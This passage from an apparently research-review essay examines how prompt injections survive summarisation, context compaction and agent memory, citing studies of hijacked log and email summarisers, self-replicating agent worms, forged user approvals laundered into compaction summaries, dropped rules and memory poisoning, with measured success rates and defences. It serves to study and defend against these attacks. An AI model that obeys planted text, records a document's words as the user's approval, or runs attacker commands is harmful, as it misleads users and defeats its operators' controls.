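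A limit on the number of compromised members becomes meaningful again if each member reads different documents, as in RobustRAG, and the attacker controls only a few of those documents. But the members must answer before they see one another's text, because one member's claim can spread to the rest. CP-WBFT and SAC don't meet this condition, because their members adopt and rewrite answers in rounds. DecentLLMs comes closer because its workers answer separately, but its evaluators still read every answer in full.

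## What a summary keeps, drops and changes

A developer can give one model a summary of another's text instead of the full text. Suppose kettle K's page asks AI assistants to name K as the best choice. One model condenses the page to three sentences, and a second model, which never sees the page, uses that summary and similar summaries of rival products to recommend a kettle. The second model sees the request only if the first includes it in its three-sentence description of the kettle.

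### The argument from rewording

A summary leaves out most of a page, and a request addressed to AI assistants seems an obvious omission because it gives a shopper no information about the kettle. The summariser also rewords what it keeps, which should weaken injections that depend on exact wording. Zha and Wang (2026), in *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms*, note that agents that summarise and paraphrase messages can weaken claims of authority, drop procedural details and leave out requests to pass the text on. Yeo and Choi (2025), in *Multimodal Prompt Injection Attacks*, include summarising untrusted text among their recommended defences. The rephrasing test by Ye and colleagues, in which attack success fell from 61% to 10%, also supports the argument.

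The argument doesn't apply to poisoned content. If K's page claims that K won a laboratory test, a good summariser will keep the claim, because shoppers want to know about test results. The claim may even become more prominent, since it was one line on a long page and is now one of three sentences.

The argument is also incomplete for instructions, because the model that summarises a page receives the attacker's text in full. An ordinary program can cut a page off after 500 words, but only a language model can summarise it. In their own experiment, Yeo and Choi asked eight models to summarise a web page with an unrelated request planted in it, after a filter had removed some common attack phrases. Four, including GPT-4o, followed the request. Yeo and Choi had to reconstruct some results from incomplete logs, and the models are now old, so the count is only a rough guide.

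Summarising therefore protects the second model only if the first one resists the planted text, or at least writes something harmless after reading it.

### Summaries that leave out an attack

A summariser can do what an attacker wants without repeating any of the attacker's words, as Pandey and Bhujang found with their security logs. They generated 200 log entries for each task. Of these, 120 recorded an attack, such as an attempt to run commands on a server, and 80 recorded ordinary traffic. In each of the 120 malicious entries, Pandey and Bhujang added planted text to one field that an intruder controls, such as the web address requested or the username tried. They used four kinds of text:

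- a direct command to ignore earlier instructions;
- a false claim of authority, such as a note from a security manager;
- an imitation of the end of the log, followed by what looked like a finished analysis;
- a command formatted to look like encoded data.

GPT-4o-mini then summarised the entries without a defence and with each of three defences. The simplest labelled each field and told the model that the contents were untrusted data. The second added a filter that replaced suspicious phrases before the model read them. The third used the labels without the filter and restricted the output to fixed templates. The table shows how often the summary of a malicious entry accepted the planted instruction, left out the attack, played it down or wrongly concluded that all was well.

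| Planted text | No defence | Labels | Labels and filter | Labels and templates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct command | 7% | 5% | 15% | 0% |
| False authority | 49% | 44% | 35% | 24% |
| Imitated analysis | 96% | 75% | 27% | 38% |
| Encoded appearance | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

In the bottom row, GPT-4o-mini ignored the text that looked encoded, and none of those summaries left out the attack or played it down. The model could therefore summarise these entries properly, so the planted text caused the failures in the other rows.

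Pandey and Bhujang report that the imitated analysis didn't produce the label "benign" under any of the defences either. They attribute the high failure rate to the number of choices a summariser has to make, such as what to leave out and how to express doubt.

The imitated analysis altered 38% of summaries (plus or minus about nine percentage points) even with templates, which should have been the strictest defence because they stop the model from writing the attacker's words at all. A template limits what the model can write but not how it interprets the entry, so planted text that changes the interpretation can still lead the model to choose a reassuring template.

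The filter held the imitated analysis to 27%, possibly because it acts before any text reaches the model, though a gap of this size could be due to chance. Pandey and Bhujang didn't test the filter and the templates together. They also used only one model and artificial logs, so the exact rates may not apply elsewhere.

Direct commands altered only 7% of undefended summaries here, so a developer who tested a summariser with those alone would have found few problems. Checking the summaries for leftover instructions wouldn't help much either, because a summary can leave out K's poor reviews without containing any instructions.

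### Whether better summarisers are easier to hijack

One possible solution is a summariser that can't do anything else. A training method called JATMO starts with a base model, which has learned to continue text but not to follow instructions, and trains it on a single task. In theory, such a model treats a planted command as more text to summarise.

Suri and McCrae (2025), in *Securing Large Language Models (LLMs) from Prompt Injection Attacks*, used JATMO to train three small models to summarise Amazon product reviews in groups of three. For comparison, they trained GPT-3.5 Turbo, which already followed instructions, on the same examples. They then tried 144 injections on each model. Half were instructions to add a particular word to the end of the summary, and half were instructions to give the current date. Quality in this table means overlap with a reference summary, from 0 to 1.

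| Model | Summary quality | Injections that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5 0.5B, JATMO | 0.29 | 10% |
| Llama 2 7B, JATMO | 0.33 | 11% |
| Qwen 1.5 4B, JATMO | 0.43 | 25% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.88 | 100% |

JATMO made the models much harder to hijack, but the ones that wrote better summaries were also hijacked more often. Suri and McCrae conclude that models that follow instructions better also follow malicious instructions better.

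I think this is weak evidence for a general rule. GPT-3.5 wrote the reference summaries, so its quality score partly measures how closely its summaries match its own writing. It is also the only one of the four models trained to follow instructions, which could explain its vulnerability regardless of how good its summaries are. The other three models would fall into this order by chance one time in six, and two of them differ by only two successful injections out of 144.

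Newer models also suggest that a better model is not necessarily more vulnerable. Claude Opus 4.5 is far more capable than any of these four, yet only 0.5% of attempts on it succeeded in the public competition run by Dziemian and colleagues. Suri and McCrae's result is still a reason not to assume that a summariser is safe because its summaries are good.

### Email summaries in Gemini and Copilot

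Researchers have also hijacked summarisers that companies offer to the public. *Phishing For Gemini* (Figueroa, 2025) described an attack on the Gmail button that summarises an email using Gemini, Google's assistant. A researcher had submitted the attack to 0DIN, Mozilla's programme that rewards reports of flaws in AI products. The email contained text that was styled to be invisible to the recipient, but Gemini still received it. Gemini summarised the visible text and then added a false warning that the user's password had been compromised, with a phone number to call.

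In this case, Gemini followed the hidden instruction to copy the warning, so nothing was lost to rewording. A summariser normally paraphrases, but it can also quote, and an injection can include an instruction to do so.

It is harder to establish what Google changed as a result. Four weeks before Figueroa's report, Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (2025) described models that detect malicious instructions in emails and files, which Google was still introducing, and a feature that removes suspicious links from summaries. After the report, Google said it had seen no evidence of anyone using this method in a real attack and that it was constantly strengthening its defences, as Kovacs reported in *Google Gemini Tricked Into Showing Phishing Message Hidden in Email*. Google did not name a specific fix in that statement.

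Android Authority's *Beware! Research shows Gmail's AI email summaries can be hacked* (2025) lists the steps Google pointed to after the report, including updating its collection of known attacks, training its models further and removing suspicious links. Removing links was already in the June announcement, and it wouldn't have stopped the demonstration, which used a phone number.

Gavish (2026) gave more detail the following April in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, writing that Google reproduces publicly disclosed attacks, generates variants of them and retrains its defences on the results. He calls indirect prompt injection "not the kind of technical problem you 'solve' and move on". According to a Google help page, Gemini may warn users about malicious content, leave it out or decline to respond. Figueroa's attack presumably entered the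 retraining process, but none of these accounts names a change that Google made because of it or reports a later test of the same attack.

Microsoft has confirmed a similar flaw more directly. The security company Permiso found that text in an email could make Microsoft's Copilot include a convincing security alert in its summary, although the behaviour varied between Outlook, Teams and Copilot's own panel. Microsoft registered a vulnerability in March 2026. GCVE's *CVE-2026-26133* (2026) describes it as an injection that could disclose information and lists versions of Copilot for Android before a certain release as affected, which implies that this release fixed it. That entry doesn't mention summaries, but Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-24950* (2026) links the same vulnerability to manipulated summaries and names Andi Ahmeti, a researcher at Permiso.

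Ahmeti said the most interesting finding was how much more convincing the attacker's text became once it appeared inside the assistant. People have learned to distrust suspicious emails, he said, but their scepticism "does not transfer to AI-generated summaries" (quoted in TechRepublic's *Researchers Uncover New Phishing Risk Hidden Inside Microsoft Copilot*). The entry for the Copilot flaw lists no known use in attacks, so both cases show only what an attacker could do.

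### Survival over several summaries

A chain of summarisers gives an injected instruction several chances to drop out. If the instruction survives each step with probability p, and the steps are independent, it survives n steps with probability pⁿ. Its chance of surviving five steps is 59% if p is 0.9 and 3% if p is 0.5. On this calculation, a long enough chain should remove most injections even if the summarisers are mediocre.

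Mahoney, Erichson and Wei used an automated search to produce text that agents would preserve and pass on, then sent it through systems that included summarisers. The attack worked in very shallow systems but did worse in those with two or more layers, where intermediate agents often diluted or removed the text. The project report gives no success rates. Searches of this kind also tend to produce strings that look like gibberish, which summarisers are unlikely to keep, so ordinary sentences might survive better. Zha and Wang, for example, have optimised text to survive summarisation.

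As with voting, assuming that the steps are independent can be misleading. Suppose half of all injections survive every summary and the other half never survive the first. The average chance of surviving five steps is then 50%, the same as for one step, rather than the 3% expected if the steps were independent. A developer who measured only the first step and assumed independence would badly overestimate the protection from a longer chain. Something like this is plausible when the same model writes every summary, because text that gets past it once will probably get past it again.

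The calculation also assumes that each step wears the text down. Some text avoids this:

- **Verbatim copies.** If a model quotes a passage or forwards a message unchanged, the next model receives the same words. At 99% per step, text survives five steps 95% of the time.
- **Links.** A summary has to preserve only an address. The next agent that opens it gets the attacker's full text again, however much of it the summary left out.
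- **Requests for repetition.** Planted text can ask each model to include it in its output. A summariser that obeys has stopped summarising, so its usual tendency to shorten and reword no longer matters.

Links are hard for a summariser to handle because a shopper may well want the address of K's page. Removing every link would make the summary safer but less useful.

### Text that asks for its own repetition

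Lee and Tiwari (2024), in *Prompt Infection*, gave an early demonstration of planted text that spreads between agents because it includes an instruction to repeat it. The first agent in each chain read an email, PDF or web page containing the text, and later agents had roles such as strategist, summariser, editor and writer. In most of the tests, an attack counted as successful if the last agent's output contained a scam, a malicious link or false content but didn't reveal the planted text.

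In one version of the chains, every agent could read the complete message history. In the other, each agent received only part of the history from the agents before it, which is closer to a chain of summaries. The attack's success was about 20% lower with partial histories, because a single agent that ignored the injected text broke the chain. With complete histories, a later agent could still pick up that text from an earlier message. Summaries therefore protect later models only if those models can't also read the original.

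Injected text without an instruction to repeat it rarely got past two agents when they shared only partial histories. The argument from rewording implies this decay, and adding the instruction largely prevented it. But the instruction also made the attack more complicated. When agents shared complete histories and the goal was to steal data, which required several agents to cooperate, the simpler text did better as the number of agents grew.

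Lee and Tiwari found that the attacks succeeded more often overall with GPT-4o than with GPT-3.5 Turbo, even though GPT-4o was better at recognising and ignoring the planted text. When GPT-4o did follow the text, it copied it more accurately and carried out the attack more reliably, whereas GPT-3.5 Turbo more often garbled the text or failed to act.

In a separate test, Lee and Tiwari simulated a town of 10 to 50 agents that talked in pairs. Each agent recalled only the three memories that scored highest for importance, relevance and recency. Planted text spread to the whole town if it also raised its own importance score, but otherwise soon died out. A summariser similarly selects the important parts of a page, so text that makes itself seem important is more likely to be kept.

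### Links, skill files and reworded instructions

Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *AgentWorm*, measured how far planted text travels by different routes. They tested it on OpenClaw, an open-source program for agents that keep files between sessions and talk to other agents in shared channels. Their attack was a worm, meaning that each infected agent tries to infect others. It made an agent write the planted text into its own configuration file, which OpenClaw loads at the start of every session, and then pass the text on by one of three routes:

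1. The agent shared a link to a web page that contained the text.
2. The agent recommended a skill, a downloadable package of instructions that contained the text.
3. The agent wrote the text out in a message.

Zhang and colleagues ran 30 chains for each route and stopped them after five hops, where a hop is one agent infecting the next. The last column of the table applies the earlier formula to the rate per hop they measured.

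| Route | Average hops, maximum five | Success per hop | Chance of five hops at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Link | 4.1 | 86% | 47% |
| Skill file | 4.8 | 96% | 82% |
| Written out by the agent | 3.0 | 74% | 22% |

With links and skill files, no model had to reproduce the text, so each agent received the same words as the first. When agents wrote the text out, it weakened as they passed it on, even though the attack included a step for checking each new copy word by word and correcting it. An order from a coordinator became a suggestion from a peer, and the instructions for changing the configuration became vaguer.

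The first two averages are close to the limit of five, so those chains might have gone much further without it. The last column is only a rough guide, because the averages don't quite match a constant rate. At 74% per hop, chains with a limit of five should average about 2.2 hops rather than 3.0.

In separate tests on single agents, skill files succeeded most often across the study's five models, at 82%, compared with 55% for instructions written out by an agent and 51% for links. On MiniMax-M2.5, the study's default model, the written-out instructions did best, at 96%, compared with 91% for skill files and 66% for links. Yet in the chains, the written-out instructions travelled the shortest distance. The single-agent tests may have defined success more strictly than the chain tests, but the change in ranking suggests that rewording weakens the attack.

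These results probably overstate the risk to a chain of summarisers in some ways. MiniMax-M2.5 was the most easily infected of the five models Zhang and colleagues tested, at 84% across all routes, compared with 40% for Kimi-K2.5. The agents were also trying to copy the text in full. A summariser that hasn't followed the injection writes only a few sentences, so it would probably lose more of the injected text.

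But attackers can try more than once. If each attempt succeeds half the time and the attacker gets three independent attempts at each step, the chance of passing a step rises from 50% to 87.5%, and the chance of passing five steps rises from 3% to 51%. In practice, repeated attempts on the same model aren't independent, so they help less. Zhang and colleagues found that allowing up to three attempts raised success against DeepSeek-V3.2 from 54% to 78%, where independent attempts would have raised it to 90%.

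An infected agent can also contact several others, so the total number of infections can grow even though any one chain is likely to break. For example, an agent that reaches three others and infects each with a probability of one half infects 1.5 agents on average. Zhang and colleagues assume five contacts per agent in their projections, which gives two new infections per agent even for Kimi-K2.5. An infection that would die out within either of two groups of agents can sustain itself when the groups can infect each other, as Matsuoka (2026) shows with a hypothetical example in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*.

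All of these calculations concern planted text that has to remain present to work, but an omission caused by planted text can last after that text is gone. Suppose K's maker has recalled the kettle, and planted text makes the first summariser leave out the recall. No later summariser can restore it without another source, however carefully it processes its input. The same applies when an agent replaces its own history with a summary.

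## Summaries that lose the record of who said what

An agent that works on a long task eventually fills its context window, the maximum amount of text a model can take in at once. The harness is the program around the model that assembles its input, runs its tools and manages its memory. When the window is nearly full, the harness has a model summarise the conversation, discards most of the original and continues from the summary. Developers call this compaction.

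A compaction summary, unlike a summary of a web page, covers text from several authors. It has to preserve both what the user asked for and what the agent found. If it attributes an attacker's words to the user, the agent may follow them as the user's instructions.

### How a document's words become the user's

Compaction in a coding agent usually works like this:

1. The harness stores the conversation as a list of messages. Each message has a role field that records whether it came from the user, the model or a tool.
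2. As the conversation nears the limit, the harness prepares it for the summarising model. Some harnesses pass on the list with its role fields. Others flatten it into one long piece of plain text, with a label before each message to show who wrote it.
3. The model writes a summary, often under headings such as the user's goals, the constraints, the work so far and the next steps.
4. The harness puts the summary in place of the older messages. Many harnesses insert it as a message from the user.

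In a flattened conversation, the labels are ordinary text, so a web page can include a fake one. Suppose a shopping agent reads the page for kettle K, where K's maker has added a line that looks like a message from the shopper approving the purchase. In the original list, the role field shows that this line came from a tool. After flattening, nothing distinguishes it from the shopper's own messages, and an accurate summariser will list the approval among the shopper's instructions. The harness then discards the page, which was the only evidence of where the line came from.

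A summariser that follows none of the planted commands can still record a forged approval as the user's decision, because recording the user's decisions is part of its task. The attacker therefore doesn't need to hijack the summariser, as the attacks on security logs and email summaries do.

Planted text survives compaction if it appears anywhere in the summary. It is laundered if the summary also attributes it to a trusted source or gives no source. If the summary says that K's page contained a line approving the purchase, the line has survived with its provenance, the record of who wrote it and how it arrived. If the summary lists the purchase as approved by the shopper, the harness has laundered the line. A search for the attacker's words would match both summaries, so it would not distinguish the two cases.

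### Nine coding agents

Dabirsiaghi (2026), in *Compaction Laundering*, tested this attack on nine harnesses for coding agents. He planted a forged message in a tool result that claimed the user had already approved a set-up command. He ran each harness's own summarising prompt five times with each of three models, preparing the conversation as that harness does. A judge model assessed whether each summary recorded the approval as the user's own instruction, and a model from a different family agreed with it on all 18 sampled cases.

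| Harness | Form of the conversation | Approval laundered |
|---|---|---|
| pi, opencode, Aider | Plain text with labels | 15 of 15 each |
| OpenHands | Plain text with labels | 14 of 15 |
| Cline | Plain text with labels | 13 of 15 |
| Codex, Gemini CLI, Qwen Code, Continue | Messages with roles | 0 of 15 each |

The forged approval often survived in the last group too, but the summaries attributed it to a document, and some flagged it as a possible injection.

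The harnesses also use different summarising prompts, so the table alone doesn't prove that flattening caused the difference. A second test provides better evidence. With pi's prompt, the approval was laundered 87% of the time when it had a forged label and 6% of the time when the same words had no label. Dabirsiaghi concludes that a harness could largely stop the attack by escaping the labels, or altering any imitation of them in a tool result, before flattening the conversation.

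Further summaries didn't remove the planted text. When Dabirsiaghi compacted conversations five times in a row with pi's prompt, 72% of them contained the text after both the first and fifth rounds. If each round had independently kept the text 72% of the time, only 19% would still have contained it after five rounds. The share with a laundered approval also stayed at 67%. In another test, pi's summaries laundered the approval in all three runs at each of seven conversation lengths, from about 2,800 to 908,000 tokens.

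### From a false approval to a command

A false approval does harm only if the agent acts on it. Dabirsiaghi first used staged runs to test whether it would, giving the summary to a new agent that could run commands in an isolated environment. When pi summarized conversations of up to about 26,000 tokens, the agent ran the attacker's command in all five runs at each length. With conversations of 112,000 and 263,000 tokens, it did so in two of five runs.

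For the other four flattening harnesses, he used long sessions and made sure the false approval reached the summary. The agent ran the command in one of five runs with each of opencode, Cline and Aider, and in four of five with OpenHands. OpenHands cuts each item short, so its summariser received a much smaller conversation. Apart from OpenHands, the success rate in long sessions was 20% to 40%. The agent never ran the command in staged control runs without the forged approval.

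Whether the user's approval was forged or real, the agent ran the command five times out of five in the shorter session and two out of five in the longer one, so recognising the forgery doesn't explain its greater caution in long sessions. Dabirsiaghi found that the approval became less prominent in summaries of longer conversations, which probably caused the drop.

He also tested the attack in the complete pi program, with a scripted user and a set-up guide on a server that he controlled. The agent read the guide, inspected the script it recommended and refused to run it. When the user asked after compaction what came next, the agent ran the script in three of six sessions with the forged line and in none of five control sessions. In one successful attack, the summary kept the agent's security concerns but added that the user had now approved the script.

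The comparison between 50% and 0% is less conclusive than it looks, for several reasons:

- If the three successes had fallen at random among the 11 sessions, all three would have been in the attacked group about 12% of the time.
- In a sixth control session, the agent ran the script before any compaction, so the comparison leaves that session out.
- The user's wording affected the result. After a bare acknowledgement, the agent didn't run the script in any of three sessions, while a mildly urgent message led it to run the script both with and without the forged line.
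- The paper contradicts itself about the cause. One passage reports that the false approval appeared in the summary in every successful attack, and another describes a success in which the summary didn't attribute an approval to the user.

Dabirsiaghi, of the company Pixee, is the paper's only author, but he has published his code and data. Only this live test used a complete product, and he kept the session short and triggered compaction by hand. The other tests used the harnesses' real prompts, but the conversations were artificial, and he wrote the simple agent that ran the commands. That agent had no permission prompts or other controls, so a harness that restricts commands could have blocked the attack at that point.

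An agent's careful reasoning can also protect it if that reasoning survives summarisation. When Dabirsiaghi put a detailed security review and refusal into the conversation, the agent ran the command in only one of 40 attacked runs, even though most summaries still contained the false approval. In the live tests, the agent never ran a script that stole credentials. All the execution tests used OpenAI models. Claude Opus 5 refused to summarise the conversation in 10 of 18 attempts, which stopped the attack at an earlier step.

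Some harmful instructions look less suspicious than a downloaded script. In a test of agents' plans, agents avoided a certain file 92% of the time when given a forged request to leave it alone, compared with 98% when the user made the request and 6% when nobody did. An attacker could use such a forged request to keep a code-reviewing agent away from a file containing a backdoor.

### Checking a summary against the user's messages

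During compaction, the harness still has the user's real messages, and Dabirsiaghi uses them to check each claim that the summary attributes to the user. If a claim resembles untrusted text more closely than it resembles anything the user wrote, by more than a set margin, the program relabels it as unattributed.

At the recommended margin, this method caught 77% of laundered claims and wrongly relabelled 2% of legitimate ones. A smaller margin caught 82% but wrongly relabelled 9%, while the largest margin tested caught 56% and wrongly relabelled none. Requiring an exact match with the user's words was impractical. It caught nearly every laundered claim, but because summaries paraphrase, it also relabelled at least 72% of the legitimate ones.

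The error rates come from 324 claims in only four clean sessions, and Dabirsiaghi wrote all the attacks before he designed the check. He expects an attacker who imitated the user's wording to evade it, so 77% is probably the most it would catch if the attacker knew about the check.

Telling the summariser to ignore instructions in the conversation works less well. Gemini CLI has a rule like this, and Dabirsiaghi tested it on flattened conversations, although Gemini CLI itself doesn't flatten them. The rule reduced laundering from 53% to 46% with an Anthropic model, from 83% to 62% with an OpenAI model and from 86% to 60% with a Zhipu model.

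### Permissions derived from a summary

A harness that keeps the roles until the model writes its summary may still insert that summary as a user message. Codex, one of the four harnesses with no laundering, does this when it compacts locally. In *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction*, Fei, Fei and colleagues (2026) recorded 1,108 automatic compactions in Codex and Claude Code. In every one, the summary became the latest user message.

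This creates a problem for safeguards that use the user's request to decide what an agent may do. In one of these, Progent, a model writes a policy that lists the permitted tools and limits how the agent can use them, and a separate program enforces it. If the user asks only how much they spent in March, the policy permits no payments, so a planted instruction to send money fails. But if the model writing the policy treats a compaction summary as the user's request, text from documents can influence what the policy permits.

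Fei and colleagues tested whether this could happen even when the user had already given the correct information:

1. The user gives the agent their landlord's account number and asks what a notice says.
2. The notice, which the attacker wrote, lists a different account for the rent. In the main test, it contains no instruction.
3. A model compacts the conversation.
4. The user asks the agent to pay this month's rent.

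GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.5 wrote 320 summaries of these conversations, using prompts from Claude Code and Codex. Policies that GPT-4o wrote from the summaries permitted a payment to the attacker's account in 91% of cases, and those that GPT-5.5 wrote did so in 59%. Neither model's policies permitted the payment when the model worked from the user's own messages.

An agent doesn't always make a payment that its policy permits. When GPT-5.4-mini acted as the agent under policies written from summaries, it paid the attacker in 33 of 80 sessions.

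Fei and colleagues had changed Progent to write a new policy for each request. Progent's own integrations write one policy per session, and a later summary can't change it. But a fixed policy often prevents the agent from doing anything the user asks for later. In tests without attacks, agents completed the user's second task in 7 of 60 sessions with a fixed policy and in 41 of 60 with a new policy for each request.

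Removing the attacker's account number from the summary doesn't always prevent payments to that account either. In other banking tests, 78 of 410 policies written from summaries without the number still permitted such a payment, because they didn't restrict who could receive the money.

### Why planted data is harder to flag

In one set of tests with planted instructions, GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.5 flagged the attacker's account or address as suspicious in 219 of the 220 summaries that kept it. But in two-request tests where a document presented the same kind of detail as plain information, they flagged it in none of 80 summaries. The resulting policies included these details in 55 of those 80 cases, compared with 9 of 79 when the document contained an instruction.

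An honest landlord has no reason to tell an AI model to send money, so an instruction like that stands out. But honest landlords do send notices containing account numbers, and a forged notice can look exactly like a real one.

Fei and colleagues prove a limit on any system that judges text without separate information about who wrote it. Let P_L be the probability distribution of everything the system reads when a legitimate source wrote a particular record, and P_A the distribution when the attacker wrote it. If the system permits an action based on that record with probability p_L in the first case and p_A in the second, then:

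```
p_L − p_A ≤ TV(P_L, P_A)
```

TV is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to the same set of texts. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they never produce the same text.

If the distance is 0.1, even the best possible detector would correctly classify only 55% of an equal mix of legitimate and forged records. A system that accepts 95% of legitimate records must accept at least 85% of forged ones. If the attacker can imitate legitimate records perfectly, the distance is 0 and the system accepts both kinds equally often.

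A system that receives only text t accepts it with some probability g(t), which can't depend on who wrote it. The acceptance rates for legitimate and forged records can therefore differ only because some texts are more common in one group than in the other. The difference is largest when the system accepts every text that is more common among legitimate records and rejects the rest, and it then equals the total variation distance between the two groups' text distributions.

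A better model can't overcome this limit, although a system can always accept fewer forgeries by also refusing more legitimate records. The limit doesn't mean that most attacks succeed, because a careless forgery may be easy to distinguish. It also applies before compaction, when role fields separate the user's messages from documents but don't separate honest documents from forged ones. Compaction removes the separation between the user's messages and documents as well.

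When a summariser does flag a planted detail, the policy names it less often. Across many tests, the policy named the attacker's account or address in 7 of 230 cases when the summary flagged it and in 349 of 536 when it didn't. Adding one warning sentence to 150 summaries reduced the rate from 61% to 39%, so the flag itself causes at least part of this difference.

### Carrying the user's words across unchanged

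Fei and colleagues propose giving the agent and the policy writer different text. The agent reads the summary, while the policy writer receives only the user's own messages and any tool results that the developer has chosen to trust. A program called a gate controls what reaches the policy writer:

1. When a user message arrives, trusted code attaches a tag calculated from the message, its place in the session and a secret key. An attacker who doesn't have the key can't make a valid tag for new text.
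2. At compaction, the harness copies all the tagged messages word for word and adds a further tag covering the complete list in order.
3. Before the model writes a policy, the gate checks the tags, the order and whether any message is missing. If a check fails, the agent receives an empty policy that permits no actions.

The order check stops an attacker from replaying an old message as a new one. The check for missing messages stops the attacker from hiding a later message in which the user cancelled a request.

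The table shows the results of 40 attacked sessions:

| Source of the policy | How the agent receives the summary | Attacks completed | User tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary | As a user message | 7 | 9 |
| Latest user message only | As a tool result | 0 | 18 |
| Gate | As a user message | 0 | 13 |
| Gate | As a tool result | 0 | 19 |

Just moving the summary into a tool result worked almost as well in this test (second row), but the policy writer then no longer sees the user's earlier messages. In the rent test, policies based only on the last message never specified who could receive the payment. With the gate, the policy blocked all 34 of the agent's attempts to pay the attacker.

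OpenAI's Codex uses a simpler filter, which keeps the user's messages separate from summaries for the model that reviews the agent's actions. Fei and colleagues built their own version, which performed as well as the gate as long as the messages stayed inside one program. But when the messages passed through a file that the agent could edit, the filter accepted old messages that an attacker had copied. The gate resisted all eight kinds of attack they tried, over 608 trials.

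The gate can't help when the user relies on a document for a detail. If the user asks the agent to pay whatever account the notice lists, the user's messages don't contain the account number, so the text-only limit applies again. The developer would need a way to authenticate the notice's source, such as a digital signature. The gate also treats text that the user pastes into a message as the user's own, even if an attacker wrote it.

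An attacker who interferes with the stored messages can also make the checks fail, which stops the agent from acting. The agent must not have access to the secret key, so an agent that runs code on the same machine needs to be isolated from the key. Fei and colleagues tested the gate on replayed sessions and haven't yet built it into a product.

The gate also controls only actions, and the agent doesn't need permission to tell a shopper which kettle to buy. If the summary repeats K's invented laboratory test as fact, the agent can still recommend K because of it.

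### Summaries that drop a rule

Compaction can also remove genuine instructions from the user or developer. Chen (2026) tested this in *Governance Decay* with nine tasks. Each began with a rule, such as a ban on emailing anyone outside the company. The agent then did harmless work before receiving a request that would break the rule.

In Chen's tests, seven models never broke the rules while they could see them, but broke them 30% of the time after one compaction, which replaces earlier context with a summary. For five of the models, Chen also checked whether each summary had kept the rule, including in tests with an attacker. The agent broke the rule in none of the 90 cases where the summary kept it and in 38% of the 315 where the summary dropped it.

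The increase was 50 percentage points for ordinary company rules, such as spending limits, but only 6 points for general safety rules, such as not disclosing a customer's social security number. Models often follow general safety rules without being told to, so tests of general safety could easily miss the problem.

In a test on five company rules, how often the rules were broken depended more on which model wrote the summary than on which model acted on it. GLM-5.1 broke them 7% of the time when it used its own summaries and 53% when it used DeepSeek's.

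Chen deliberately kept the summaries short, so the 30% figure may not apply to products that allow longer ones. When he varied the word limit, agents broke the rules 7% of the time with 300-word summaries and 28% with 15-word summaries.

An attacker can plant a request for the summariser to leave out a rule. A fixed request had little effect overall, and agents broke the rules 28% of the time, compared with 30% after ordinary compaction. Chen then tried six strategies on three models and kept the best one for each model, which raised the rate to between 65% and 100%. However, a long planted document without such a request had produced rates of 40% to 85% on the same tasks. The best strategy therefore added 15 to 45 percentage points, and choosing the best of six after seeing the results probably exaggerates its effect.

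When this attack works, even tracing the source of each sentence in the summary wouldn't reveal that a rule was missing.

In Chen's tests, violations increased with repeated compaction, reaching 78% after four rounds, but the forged approvals in Dabirsiaghi's tests persisted through five. Different prompts may explain the difference, since pi's summaries have a section for the user's constraints, whereas Chen's summariser focused on continuing the task. An agent could still lose a real rule during compaction while keeping a false approval.

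Chen's remedy, Constraint Pinning, stores the rules separately and puts them back word for word after each compaction. This reduced violations to 0% in the main tests, including those with fixed attacks. In a separate test, agents with pinned rules still completed 99% of permitted actions. Like the gate, the method keeps the summariser away from text that carries authority.

Pinning is weaker against planted text that appears after the summary and claims to be an update from the operator, the company that runs the agent. Such text made agents break pinned rules 17% of the time. A note that nothing in the conversation could override the rules reduced this to 10%, but the agent still had to judge from text alone whether the update was real. Chen concludes that operators need a separate channel for changing the rules, one that text in the conversation can't imitate.

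### Summaries written to long-term memory

Some agents save summaries to a long-term memory that they use in later sessions. In a memory poisoning attack, an attacker gets false or harmful text into this memory. The attacker only has to succeed once, because the saved text can affect later sessions in which the agent never sees the original page.

In *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026) tested memory poisoning on two agent programs, OpenClaw and HERMES. One type of attack targeted memories written during compaction by repeating a claim across the material the agent read, so that the summariser would treat the claim as important.

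| Result | OpenClaw | HERMES |
|---|---|---|
| Planted claim entered memory | 45% | 85% |
| Saved claim affected a later session | 11% | 70% |
| Both steps succeeded | 5% | 60% |

The last row is the product of the first two. The later requests were on related subjects. HERMES loads its memory at the start of every session, while OpenClaw's agent has to search for a memory before using it. This probably explains much of the difference in the second row.

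Repetition doesn't always help the attacker. When Dabirsiaghi repeated a forged approval four times in a long conversation, the approval reached the summary in all five runs, but the agent never ran the command. With a single copy, the agent ran it in two of five runs. He suggests that the summariser treated the repeated lines as boilerplate and made them less prominent.

Dash and colleagues used only one model, GPT-OSS-120B, and in some tests they supplied the planted text directly instead of having the agent fetch it. They also tested existing injection detectors on all their types of memory attack. The best detector, PromptArmor, caught 84% of attacks with obvious signs, such as explicit commands, but only 43% of those that looked like ordinary facts or records of past work.

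Other agents use a separate model, called a memory manager, that reads the conversation and selects what to save about the user. In *Hidden in Memory*, Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) planted text in documents to make such managers save invented preferences and beliefs. The managers saved them in 14% of tests with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the assistant and in 54% to 86% with five other models. This is also laundering, because the manager records a document's claim as a fact about the user.

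The memory system retrieved at least 90% of these false memories in later conversations on related subjects. Once retrieved, they influenced the assistant's behaviour 42% to 85% of the time, depending on the model. They rarely had an effect in conversations on unrelated subjects. A false memory that the shopper prefers K could therefore stay unnoticed until the shopper next asks about kettles.

Instructions not to save such material had mixed results. In tests where the assistant saved its own memories, one optimised prompt reduced false memories of this kind to 6% with Kimi-K2.6, but an attack adapted to that prompt raised the figure to 65%. Huang, Zhang and Jia (2026) found in *When Malicious Instructions Persist* that a warning in the prompt often kept harmful rules out of memory in Claude Code and OpenClaw, but gave limited protection once a rule had been saved.

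Dash and colleagues recommend recording the source of each memory so that the agent can give less weight to one that came from an untrusted page. The harness has to record the source when it saves the memory, because in a later session the agent has only the saved text and can't tell where it came from.

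## Restricting what one model can pass to the next

An injected instruction can pass from one model to the next in a summary, a draft or a saved memory because all of these are free text. A developer can prevent this by letting a model that reads untrusted pages return only values in a fixed format that has no room for an instruction, such as yes or no, a number, or an item from a list.

### A score in place of a summary

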